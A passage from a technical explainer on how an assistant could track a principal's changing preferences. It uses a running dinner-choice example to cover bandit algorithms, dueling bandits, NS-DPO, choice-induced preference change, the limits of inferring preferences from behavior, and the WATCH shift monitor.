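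The guarantee holds if changes are at least of order √(T ln T) evenings apart, which is 83 for 1,000 evenings before any constant factor. Under that condition the regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible. The known limits are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| How preferences change over T evenings | Best guaranteed regret with K dishes |
|---|---|
| Not at all | √(KT) |
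| N abrupt changes | √(KNT) |
| Total change of V, in any pattern | (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |
| Changes at a steady rate | proportional to T |

These rates describe performance over long periods, and the constants they leave out can matter more for a single principal. An earlier general-purpose method, MASTER, has near-optimal guarantees for both abrupt changes and drift. But Huang and colleagues report that its test for changes never triggers in periods shorter than 143 billion rounds. They consider finding efficient methods for slow drift largely an open problem.

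The simulations also suggest that forced exploration matters less in practice than in theory. Over 100,000 rounds, a low rate of forced tests did better than a higher one, presumably because the bandit algorithm already tries weaker options occasionally. Over ten million rounds, average regret was 20,729 with forced tests and 22,260 without them, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only 20 runs of each and results varied widely between runs.

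*A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) extends the approach to options whose state changes on its own, such as a dish that regains its appeal after a week off the menu. Its method achieves regret of the same order while making forced tests less and less often until the next restart.

### Thompson sampling with changepoint detection

Thompson sampling needs no separate schedule of tests. Each evening the assistant draws a plausible acceptance rate for every dish from its current beliefs and offers the dish with the highest draw. It thereby offers each dish with the probability that this dish is the best. Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, combined this with the run-length probabilities that Adams and MacKay's method computes:

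1. Draw a run length, the time since the last change, from its current probabilities.
2. For each dish, draw an acceptance rate using only the evidence from that run.
3. Offer the dish with the highest draw.
4. Update the run-length probabilities and the evidence with her reaction.

In one version, a change affects all dishes at once. In another, each dish has its own run length, which works well for dishes the assistant hasn't offered for a while. Suppose changes come once a year on average and the assistant last offered the vegetarian dish 100 evenings ago, when it was sure of the 20% rate. The chance that the rate has changed since then is 24%. If every new rate is equally likely, a changed rate has an even chance of being above the 50% for meat, so the assistant has about a 12% chance of offering the vegetarian dish that evening. It would usually have tried the dish sooner, after roughly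 a month.

The method does well when its assumptions hold. In a simulation with a million rounds and simultaneous changes about every 10,000 rounds, the first version picked a worse option about 5,900 times, compared with 15,500 for discounted UCB and 178,300 for ordinary UCB. But in a set of environments from a 2006 competition, where most of the changes were periodic, it made almost twice as many mistakes as discounted UCB. Mellor and Shapiro give no theoretical guarantee, so an assistant would have to test the method on realistic patterns of change before relying on it.

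### When the feedback is a comparison

If the assistant puts two dishes on the menu and the principal picks one, the assistant learns which she prefers but not how much she likes either. This is a dueling bandit problem. Each entry P(i, j) of a preference matrix gives the probability that she picks dish i over dish j. In the running example, P(meat, vegetarian) falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

The natural favorite is the Condorcet winner, a dish she picks more than half the time against every other dish. There may be no such dish, for instance if she tends to pick meat over lentils, lentils over fish and fish over meat. An alternative that always exists is the Borda winner, the dish with the best average result against all others. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) derives an optimal regret bound for a benchmark of this kind.

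The usual regret is the average margin by which the Condorcet winner, her favorite dish, would beat the two dishes on the menu, where a margin is the probability of winning minus one half. It reaches zero only if the assistant lists her favorite twice, which makes little sense for a dinner menu. Weak regret counts only the better of the two dishes, so a menu with her favorite and an experimental dish has zero weak regret. The assistant's task is therefore much easier when it can offer two dishes instead of one.

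Kolpaczki and colleagues propose a simple algorithm for weak regret, Beat the Winner Reset:

1. Keep one dish on the menu as the incumbent and line up the others as challengers.
2. Offer the incumbent with the first challenger every evening until one of them has won a set number of times.
3. The winner becomes or remains the incumbent, and the loser goes to the back of the line.
4. Require more wins in each further round that the same incumbent survives. When a challenger takes over, go back to the shortest rounds.

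If her favorite always wins at least 80% of the time, the first round goes to seven wins, and the tenth round with the same incumbent goes to 19. The algorithm doesn't need the number of changes or the length of service as inputs, but the round lengths depend on the smallest margin by which her favorite beats another dish.

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gave the first algorithms with guarantees for the usual, stricter regret. Two copies of a weighting scheme like Rexp3's each choose a dish, and each copy earns a reward when the principal picks its dish. Every evening, each copy adds a small share of the total weight to every dish, so that a dish she has long ignored can regain weight. The regret rates are the same as for ordinary bandits, √(KNT) and (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). If the assistant doesn't know the number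 of changes N, the first rate worsens to N√(KT), which is three times as large for nine changes.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removed the need to know N and counted only changes in the Condorcet winner. Suppose the principal picks meat over lentils and over fish 55% of the time, but her preference between lentils and fish reverses completely every evening. The preference matrix then changes every evening, but meat remains the Condorcet winner. The algorithm drops dishes that do too badly over some stretch of evenings, brings them back in randomly scheduled trials and starts over when no good dish is left. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of times the Condorcet winner changes.

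Even a change of winner may not matter if it is small or brief. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) calls a shift significant when it leaves no safe dish. With K dishes, a dish stops being safe when its regret over some stretch of evenings exceeds √(K × length of the stretch). For three dishes and 100 evenings, the limit is about 17, so the favorite would have to beat the dish by an average margin of about 17 percentage points. The paper examines whether an algorithm can reach a regret of order √(K × significant shifts × T) over T evenings without knowing the number of significant shifts.

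It can if, on every evening, the dishes have a ranking that meets two conditions. For any dishes A, B and C in that order:

- Strong stochastic transitivity: A beats C by at least as large a margin as A beats B, and as B beats C.
- Stochastic triangle inequality: A's margin over C is at most the sum of those two margins.

If the principal picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, she must pick A over C between 60% and 70% of the time. The logistic choice model gives 69% and always satisfies the conditions that set these two limits.

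Without them, tracking can fail completely. Suppose a coin flip decides each evening whether the principal will always pick meat over lentils or always lentils over meat. Fish ranks between the two but is almost level with both. Fish is therefore safe every evening, and no significant shift ever occurs. But over many evenings every pair of dishes looks like a fair coin flip, so the assistant can't find out that fish is the safe dish. If it guessed fish, it would do badly with another principal whose choices look the same but for whom meat is the safe dish. Suk and Agarwal prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least T/8 in some case of this kind. The example violates the triangle inequality, because on some evenings meat beats lentils by the largest possible margin even though meat barely beats fish and fish barely beats lentils. A second construction violates transitivity instead.

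The result is weak evidence against tracking a principal whose tastes change once a year, because the example works only if a principal's preferences flip on about half of all evenings. The earlier guarantees still hold when there are few changes.

### Discounting old preferences in language models

Developers fine-tune language models on comparisons too, typically pairs of responses of which a person preferred one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on such pairs without a separate reward model. It assumes the logistic choice model and treats all pairs alike, regardless of age. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, published first in 2024, brought discounting to this setting. Their method, NS-DPO, multiplies the training loss of each pair by

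γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time step at which the person expressed the preference, T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a pair loses half its weight about every 14 steps, and the oldest of 100 steps counts for 0.6% as much as the latest.

Experiments with NS-DPO, a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) for changing preferences, used Llama-2-7B and simulated changes over 100 time steps. In one test, the preferred answers to opinion questions moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with an accuracy above 60%, compared with around 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the date to the prompt hardly helped ordinary DPO. In another test, one reward model labeled the pairs before a change point and a different one labeled them afterward. NS-DPO was up to 20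 percentage points more accurate than DPO when the change was late and affected most pairs, and it did as well as DPO when nothing changed.

In one test of NS-DPO, the data switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and Son and colleagues calculated the discount factor γ from the true date of the switch, which an assistant wouldn't know. The other language-model tests used a fixed γ of 0.95, so the benefit doesn't depend on knowing the date, but choosing how much to discount is still as hard as choosing the length of a window. The two tests with changing reward models also used 10,000 to 15,000 pairs each, far more than one principal is likely to provide. NS-DPO also learns from a fixed dataset, so it doesn't address the problem of options that the assistant has stopped offering.

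Forgetting also raises the amount of data needed. The theoretical bound on NS-DPO's loss falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas comparable bounds for constant preferences fall with the square root. An assistant would therefore need 16 times as many comparisons to halve the bound, rather than four times as many.

Later papers apply forgetting to different parts of training. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a decay weight within a single long conversation, where the user's preferences can change from turn to turn. *ATLAS* (2026) updates DPO's reference model, which normally stays fixed and limits how far the trained model moves. In its analysis, regular updates can keep regret per round falling toward zero under drift, while a fixed reference can cause a constant loss per round. The paper describes this analysis as intentionally stylized because it omits several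 parts of the actual training procedure.

### Low regret without a diagnosis

An algorithm can adapt well without detecting most changes, let alone explaining them. In the hardest simulation by Huang and colleagues, changes came every 32 rounds on average, and their procedures detected only 2% to 6% of them. The best version still had a regret of about 12,800, compared with 17,000 for UCB without detection. When changes were rare, detecting more of them didn't ensure lower regret. One version detected 8.5 of 9.6 changes on average and had a regret of 2,030, while another detected 7.7 and had a regret of 972. The second had lower regret because it used a more efficient bandit algorithm between changes.

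Sliding windows and discounting don't test whether anything changed. If vegetarian guests stay with the principal for two months, an assistant with a short window will switch to vegetarian dinners during the visit and return to meat afterward. It would do the same if her own tastes had changed and then changed back. This is often good enough for choosing tonight's dinner.

The cause of a preference shift matters for longer-term decisions, such as whether to cancel the principal's monthly butcher delivery or only pause it. Low dynamic regret also doesn't rule out that the assistant changed her preferences, because the measure compares each offer with what she likes best at that moment, even if earlier offers are the reason she likes it.

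## Separating a change of preference from noise

An alarm from a change-point test makes chance an unlikely explanation for a change in the principal's choices. But noise can still look like a preference shift in ways that collecting more data doesn't fix. Psychologists encountered one such problem in an experiment they repeated for more than fifty years.

### The free-choice experiment

In the experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The sum of the rise and the fall is called the spread. Most researchers explained it by cognitive dissonance. On this account, turning down something good is uncomfortable, and people ease the discomfort by liking it less afterward, so choosing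 changes their preferences.

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) argue that the ratings can spread apart even if nobody's preferences change. They assume only that ratings and choices both reflect preferences to some degree and that ratings contain errors. The choice then reveals something about the person's preferences that the first rating missed.

For example, suppose half of all dishes are worth 6 to the principal and half are worth 8, and each rating she gives is randomly one point too high or one point too low. If she rates two dishes 7, each may be a 6 that she overrated or an 8 that she underrated. In half of such pairs, one dish is two points better than the other. Suppose she picks the better one 80% of the time, and picks at random when the two are equal. The dishes she picks then have an average true value of 7.3, and those she rejects 6.7.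 If she rates the dishes again, her new errors will average out to zero, so she will rate the picked dishes 0.6 points higher on average than the rejected ones, although her preferences never changed.

Many experiments had a control group that rated the items twice without choosing between them, but the usual comparison with this group was still biased. In a common version, participants rank fifteen items and then choose between the ones they ranked seventh and ninth. Across studies, about 25% of participants choose the item they had ranked lower, and researchers excluded these people when they compared the groups. Everyone remaining in the choice group had therefore chosen the item they ranked higher, while the control group still included people who would have chosen the lower-ranked one.

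Chen and Risen also had some participants choose only after rating the items twice. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart between the first rating and the second, even though the choice came too late to affect either.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the free-choice experiment with artificial participants whose preferences were fixed. In each of 10,000 runs, ten participants rated 80 items, chose between items with equal ratings, and rated all the items again. The ratings of chosen and rejected items moved apart after hard choices but hardly at all after easy ones. When both items were attractive, the change came mostly from a lower rating for the rejected item, and when both were unattractive, mostly from a higher rating for the chosen one. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the same pattern,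 so finding it in real data had seemed to confirm the theory.

The simulations also show that more noise doesn't always increase the spread. Errors in the first rating widen it, because items with equal ratings then differ more in true value. Errors in the second rating can hide that difference, and careless choices reveal less about it. In the dinner example, the spread would be one point if the principal always picked the better dish and zero if she flipped a coin.

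Chen and Risen had also offered a proof that fixed preferences always produce a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong because it assumes that if someone first rates one item two points above another, the second ratings will also be two points apart on average. Part of the first gap is usually error, so the gap tends to shrink. In the example above, if the principal rates one dish 9 and another 5, their true values can only be 8 and 6, so the second ratings will be two points apart on average instead of four. If she picks the better dish 80% of the time, the spread is −1.2. Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the spread must be positive when the first ratings are equal, as long as equal ratings don't guarantee equal preferences and the errors in ratings and choices are independent.

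Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the older experiments are still informative. If those experiments had measured only an artifact, some should have found a negative spread, but they consistently found a positive one. This argument is fairly weak because researchers usually chose items with similar ratings, for which the artifact tends to be positive. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also acknowledge that studies with negative results may have gone unpublished.

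### What remains after the correction

Studies that remove the artifact are better evidence. One method is to subtract the spread measured in a group that chooses only after both ratings. Another is to make the choice uninformative. In an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues that Izuma and Murayama describe, participants believed they were choosing between two vacation destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed nonsense letters, so the choice couldn't reflect a preference. Participants still raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not when a computer made the choice.

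In 2013, Izuma and Murayama combined the four suitable studies they had and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence of publication bias. So choosing probably changes preferences, though by less than psychologists had thought.

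A change must last to count as a preference shift, and it is less clear whether this one does. Sharot and colleagues had participants rate the items again three years later. Izuma and Murayama note that the published results include no significant difference from the control condition at that point. They also note that participants made the control choices three years after the others, so the two sets of choices may have contained different amounts of noise.

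An assistant can easily reproduce the artifact. Suppose that every few months it reviews the principal's favorites, the dishes she rated 9. In the example, their true value is 8, so their average rating will drop by a point at the next review, and the assistant may conclude that she is getting tired of them. It would make the opposite mistake with the dishes she rated 5. To avoid this, the assistant can pick the favorites by one rating and use a second, which played no part in the selection, as the baseline for measuring change. The average will then stay at 8 unless her tastes change. An assistant that monitors 50 preferences and looks closely only at the one that seems to have moved most has the same problem and needs the same remedy.

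### How stable preferences are

How readily an assistant should infer a shift depends on how often preferences really change, but the same noise affects measurements of that rate. The largest relevant dataset, the HorizonBench survey, contains 83,024 ratings of people's preferences before and after planned events. An estimated 17.5% of events came with a large change, defined as ratings moving by at least three points. This estimate depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 69.6% at one point and falling to 6.6% at four.

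The main estimate also lacks a comparison with planned events that didn't happen. Someone who canceled a planned hiking trip would probably also give somewhat different ratings two weeks later, so only the additional change among people who went could be due to the trip. Li and colleagues recorded which events participants delayed or canceled but left them out of this estimate.

By a rough calculation, random errors with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in every rating would alone produce the 17.5%. But they would also produce about 70% at the two-point threshold, where the survey found 45.7%, so equal noise in everyone's ratings doesn't fit the data well. Careless participants could also explain the result. Someone who answers entirely at random would appear to have changed after about 77% of events, so the whole 17.5% could come from a little under a quarter of participants answering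 this way. That seems unlikely, since the surveys included attention checks, but a smaller number of careless participants could account for part of it. The true rate of large changes is probably lower than the published one, but nobody can tell how much lower without the missing comparison.

In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), 19 computer scientists used an AI agent that writes research reports. For each of their questions, the agent proposed about eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the scientists selected the ones they wanted. Five months later, 18 of them made their selections again for four of their questions.

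Their new selections matched the old ones with an F1 score of 0.67. F1 combines the share of second-round selections that were also selected the first time with the share of first-round selections that were selected again. The researchers calculated it separately for selected and rejected actions and averaged the two. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and someone who selected the same number of actions at random each time would score about 0.5. GPT-5, an OpenAI model given only each person's earlier selections, scored 0.66 at predicting the original choices, about the same as the people's own later selections.

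Individual scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.95, although with only about 32 actions per person, some of this range is due to chance. Some participants gave reasons for changing their selection. One had wanted an action that would interpret a problem in a new way but was now "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another had asked for definitions to suit the intended audience, then dropped them because the report was now for the participant's own use. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just noise. These examples support that conclusion but don't show what share of the changes had such reasons, and people can also invent a reason for an accidental change. The second participant's reason also suggests that their circumstances changed more than their taste.

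One way to separate noise from real change is to repeat the question after different intervals. Constant noise lowers the agreement between two answers equally whether they are a week or a year apart, while changing preferences make agreement fall as the interval grows. *DRACULA* has only one interval, so it doesn't allow this comparison, but the HorizonBench survey does because participants also rated the same 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food and crowded places, about every two weeks. An assistant can make the same comparison using choices its principal makes repeatedly.

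### More noise or a different taste

So far the noise has been constant. An increase in noise is harder to recognize because it also changes the principal's average choices. In the logistic choice model, a fall in the share of meat from 80% to 67% means the product of beta and the utility difference has halved, from 1.39 to 0.69. Either beta has halved because the principal chooses more carelessly, or meat has lost half its utility advantage over the vegetarian dish.

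Other choices can distinguish the two. A lower beta moves all her choices toward 50%, while a change in the value of meat affects only choices that involve meat. Suppose that at first beta is 1 and the vegetarian dish is worth 0 to her, fish 0.69 and meat 1.39. She also picks coffee over tea on 95% of mornings. The model then predicts:

| Choice | Before | Beta halves | Meat loses half its advantage |
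|---|---|---|---|
| Meat over vegetarian | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| Fish over vegetarian | 67% | 59% | 67% |
| Meat over fish | 67% | 59% | 50% |
| Coffee over tea | 95% | 81% | 95% |

The fall to 50% in the running example is easier to interpret. Carelessness alone could explain it only if beta were zero, and then she would also choose coffee only half the time. If meat has instead lost its whole advantage, she still prefers coffee as before but picks meat over fish only 33% of the time.

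Choices with a clear favorite are the most useful for detecting carelessness. If beta has halved, about 25 breakfasts are enough on average to make that explanation 20 times as likely as a change in the value of meat. Comparing fish with the vegetarian dish would take about 210 dinners, because 59% is hard to tell from 67%. If the value of meat has changed and beta hasn't, the assistant needs about 37 breakfasts to reach the same odds in the other direction. These figures assume that the two explanations were equally likely at the start and that the assistant knows the old shares.

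The comparison also assumes that beta is the same at breakfast and at dinner. Someone with a stressful job may choose coffee with care in the morning and tap the first dish she sees at night. Because her coffee choices stay consistent, the assistant would miss her carelessness at dinner and wrongly conclude that she had lost her taste for meat. It is safer to compare choices she makes at about the same time and in the same way, such as the main course and the dessert.

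A second problem is that her utilities may all shrink together. If she loses interest in food and every difference between dishes matters half as much to her, her choices among dishes change exactly as if beta had halved. Separating these two cases takes variation in price, not just more dinners. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.35 units of utility to her. She then picks meat half the time when it costs about $4 more than the vegetarian dish, because the surcharge cancels meat's advantage. If she becomes careless, that point stays at $4, but her choices change less as the surcharge rises or falls from there. If she cares half as much about food, the point falls to $2. The assistant can therefore use varying prices to separate beta from utility even with a single pair of dishes, as long as the value of a dollar to her hasn't changed too.

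### Mistakes that aren't random

The logistic model treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A learning algorithm then had to infer from their behavior which of 64 candidate reward functions was theirs.

When the algorithm modeled the bias correctly, it often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This happened in at least one setting for every type of irrationality but one. Random noise is the simplest example, because a principal who never acted against her preferences wouldn't reveal how strong they are.

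When the algorithm treated systematic biases as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. Suppose the principal wants to eat less meat but gives in when she is very hungry, as she usually is by nine in the evening. The logistic model would infer her preference directly from the 80% of dinners at which she chooses meat. If she starts having dinner at six and that share falls to 50%, the model would also infer a change of preference, although her preference has stayed the same.

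Chan and colleagues found that a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random noise. So the assistant needs to know roughly what the principal's biases are, but it doesn't need an exact theory of them. These results come from simulations, in which the true reward function is known. Nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so the assistant can't check its model of her biases against it.

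### Why behavior alone can't settle it

An assistant might hope to learn the principal's preferences and her biases together, if it observes her for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the result, the policy π, and looks for pairs that satisfy

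p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. Any reward function is therefore compatible with what the person does. This holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so more behavioral data can't help.

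This problem is deeper than the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where either wanting the butcher's meat or wanting to chat with the butcher could explain the principal's Saturday visits. The observer in that example could narrow down the reward by watching her in other settings, because it knew how she turns preferences into actions. Now the observer knows neither her preferences nor how she acts on them.

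The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward function can be turned into the policy by a very short program, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are almost exactly that simple, because each consists of the policy and a few extra instructions:

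| What the principal wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit that happens to match her record |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid everything she does | As badly as possible |

A reasonable account of her is that she enjoys meat, worries about animals and gives in when hungry. This account contains more information than her behavior alone, so it is likely to be more complex than the other three accounts. Reversing it gives an account of about the same complexity, in which she has the opposite preferences and is systematically wrong about how to satisfy them.

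Even in the logistic model, opposite preferences can produce the same choices. A principal with a beta of 1 who prefers meat by 1.39 picks it 80% of the time. A principal with a beta of −1 who prefers the vegetarian dish by 1.39 also picks meat 80% of the time, because a negative beta means that she tends to pick what she likes less. The assistant can't distinguish these two cases from dinner choices alone, so it assumes that beta is positive because people usually choose what they like.

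Any change in the principal's behavior can also be explained either by a change in her reward function with her planner fixed, or by a change in her planner with her reward function fixed. The table with coffee and fish separated carelessness from a change of taste only under the assumptions that a single beta governs all her choices and that a change in the value of meat doesn't affect the other values. Without those assumptions, she could have become careless only about meat.

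One objection to the argument is that it would also show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial state, and scientists don't consider that distinction hopeless. The proof about simplicity is also less exact than the first theorem, because it requires a "reasonable" programming language and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. In a contrived language, the sensible account could be the shortest.

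*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the theorem, considers two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, but a physicist can use either one because the predictions are the same. An assistant can't do this with two accounts of its principal's preferences. Both may predict that she picks meat on 80% of evenings, but the assistant should buy more meat if one is true and keep meat away from her if the other is.

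Armstrong and Mindermann call for normative assumptions rather than concluding that the task is hopeless. These are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation alone can't supply. They point out that people constantly judge each other to be irrational and often agree, so people must already share many such assumptions. Anyone who watched the principal order a steak at nine in the evening, an hour after she swore off meat, would recognize a lapse rather than a change of preference.

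This seems to be the right reply for an assistant. The assistant can start from assumptions that most people would accept, such as that the principal usually picks what she likes and that stress affects many of her choices at once. Asking about her preferences can help too, but the theorem still applies because her answers are also behavior, and the assistant has to assume that she usually means what she says.

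## Separating a change of preference from changed circumstances and beliefs

Suppose the principal picks meat on 90% of evenings with guests and on 40% of evenings alone. At first she has guests on 80% of evenings, so her overall meat share is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Then several friends move away, and she has guests on only 20% of evenings. Her overall share falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, although she still picks meat at the same rate in each situation.

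Statisticians call this kind of change, where only the situations differ, covariate shift. In a concept shift, her choice in the same situation changes. If guests kept coming on 80% of evenings but her meat share on those evenings fell from 90% to 52.5%, the overall share would also fall to 50%. An assistant that only counts meat dinners can't tell the two cases apart.

### Testing choices given the situation

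The remedy is to model how likely each choice is in a given situation and test only whether those probabilities have changed. Revealed-preference tests already do this for prices and budgets. For guests, the assistant could keep a separate CUSUM for each situation or combine the evidence in a single CUSUM.

In the logistic model, a loss of taste for meat lowers its utility on every evening. Suppose it drops by 1.39, the amount that turns a share of 80% into 50%. Her meat share then falls from 90% to 69% with guests and from 40% to 14% alone. A CUSUM designed for this change adds the following to its sum:

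| Situation | She picks meat | She picks vegetarian |
|---|---|---|
| With guests | −0.26 | +1.12 |
| Alone | −1.03 | +0.36 |

A vegetarian dinner with guests raises the sum about three times as much as one she eats alone, because it used to be rare. While her preferences stay the same, the increments are negative on average with or without guests, so having fewer guests doesn't push the sum upward. If her taste changes and guests come as often as before, the test detects the change in about 42 evenings, compared with about 56 for a CUSUM that uses only the overall share, which falls from 80% to 58%.

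This is easy with one circumstance. With six yes-or-no circumstances, such as guests, weekends and hot weather, there are 64 situations, and 300 evenings give fewer than five observations of each on average. The assistant then needs a model that applies evidence from one situation to others, and a way to monitor that model.

### How WATCH works

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that works with any predictive model. One example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital needs no alarm if it starts to see more young adults, whose risk the model already predicts well. But if a new germ makes children much sicker, the hospital has to retrain the model, because the relation between age and risk has changed. For an assistant, the model would predict the principal's dinner from the situation.

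The monitor first gives every evening a score for how surprising the choice was. If the model gives meat a probability of 90% with guests, a vegetarian dinner with guests scores 0.9 and a meat dinner 0.1. It then computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of all scores, including tonight's, that are at least as high as tonight's, with ties broken at random. In the dinner example, this gives:

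| Evening | Score | p-value | Frequency with many guests | Frequency with few guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests, vegetarian | 0.9 | 0 to 0.08 | 8% | 2% |
| Alone, meat | 0.6 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 8% | 32% |
| Alone, vegetarian | 0.4 | 0.16 to 0.28 | 12% | 48% |
| Guests, meat | 0.1 | 0.28 to 1 | 72% | 18% |

Like the ranks in Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's test, these p-values are spread evenly over their range as long as nothing changes. Once guests become rare, 82% of the p-values are below 0.28.

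The monitor measures such imbalances by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and, after each evening, multiplies it by

1 + ε × (p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the stake by 1.46 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The gambler spreads the stake over the three bets, using only past p-values to decide how. If all p-values are equally likely, the bets are fair, and the probability that the stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

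In the example with fewer guests, a gambler who always bet on small p-values would typically reach 100 after about 23 evenings. That alarm would correctly detect a change, but it would be useless to an assistant monitoring for changes in preferences.

WATCH avoids it by weighting each old evening by the new frequency of its situation divided by the old frequency. Evenings with guests went from 80% to 20%, so each old evening with guests counts for 0.25. Evenings alone went from 20% to 80%, so each old evening alone counts for 4. The four p-value ranges in the table then become 2%, 32%, 48% and 18% wide, which matches the new frequencies exactly. The bets are fair again, and only a change in her choices within a situation can make the stake grow reliably.

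The assistant doesn't know the new frequencies in advance. WATCH therefore runs a second betting test that looks only at the situations. When that test detects a change, a classifier starts learning to tell new situations from old ones, and its output provides the weights. The two tests together also give a diagnosis:

| Test on situations | Main test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
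| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

A covariate shift is extreme when the weights can't correct it, usually because the old record contains few or no comparable situations. If the principal moves abroad and eats in a canteen every evening, no weighting of her old dinners at home will predict what she picks there.

### What the experiments found

Prinster and colleagues first tested whether WATCH avoids unnecessary alarms. In data on Americans' medical spending, they changed the mix of people after 500 observations in a way that made predictions no worse. A standard betting test without weights raised alarms anyway, but WATCH didn't. In image data, WATCH also raised no alarm after mild and medium changes in brightness, but it did when 70% of the images were strongly altered.

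For harmful concept shifts, they measured the detection delay in three datasets, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm:

| Data | WATCH | Tracking the prediction error directly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The standard test without weights was about as fast as WATCH, so the weights barely slowed detection. When only the average false-alarm interval was limited, to 20,000 observations, WATCH's advantage over error tracking mostly shrank. WATCH needed 102, 156 and 143 observations, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for error tracking. For daily dinners, these delays come to between three and six months, which is slow but still of some use.

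The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker. In the medical data, the results of the two tests matched the predictions in the table for all three kinds of change, but the published curves are averages over 200 runs. They don't show how often a single run leads to the right diagnosis, and an observer has only one run from a given principal.

Events that change a person's tastes often change her situation too, which is a more serious problem for an assistant. Suppose the principal moves in with a vegetarian partner, has fewer guests and loses her taste for meat. Both tests raise an alarm, and WATCH's rule attributes the alarms to an extreme covariate shift.

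The guarantee also requires that tonight's observation not depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in the fifth version of their paper, after finding a counterexample in which a gambler could expect to gain 8.3% on a bet even though nothing had changed. Their experiments meet the condition, but a principal who avoids eating the same dish two days in a row violates it.

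### Circumstances that the assistant doesn't record

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows about the guests. If it doesn't, "the same situation" means only "dinner", so the fall from 80% to 50% is a concept shift by definition. Using better weights or observing more evenings won't reveal the mistake.

Incomplete records cause the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the principal's calendar lists only half of the evenings when she has guests. While she has guests on 80% of evenings, two-thirds of the evenings with no guests listed actually have guests, and her meat share on those unlisted evenings is 73%. After her friends move away, only one in nine of the evenings with no guests listed has guests, and the share drops to 46%. An assistant that tries to control for guests by comparing only these evenings would wrongly conclude that she now likes meat less when she eats alone.

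The assistant can at least work out how large a hidden circumstance would have to be. If a circumstance is either present or absent, the change it causes in the overall share is

(difference in meat share between the two situations) × (change in how often the circumstance occurs)

In the example, that is 50 points × 0.6 = 30 points. A circumstance that makes a difference of only 20 points couldn't explain a 30-point fall, even if it went from occurring every evening to never occurring. So a small fall could have many hidden causes, but a 30-point fall needs one that strongly affects dinner and has become much more or less common. An assistant that handles the principal's calendar, shopping and travel would probably notice some sign of such a change, but it can't rule out an unnoticed one.

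### People who are still learning

The principal's beliefs are harder to record than circumstances such as the presence of guests. But the assistant often sees the experiences that change those beliefs, such as the first time she tries a dish, and it can model how she learns from these experiences.

Giles and Chan, whose simulations showed how badly an algorithm does when it ignores learning, also tested the remedy. Their algorithm keeps one simulated learner for every candidate reward function and repeats three steps:

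1. Compute how probable each simulated learner makes the person's next actions.
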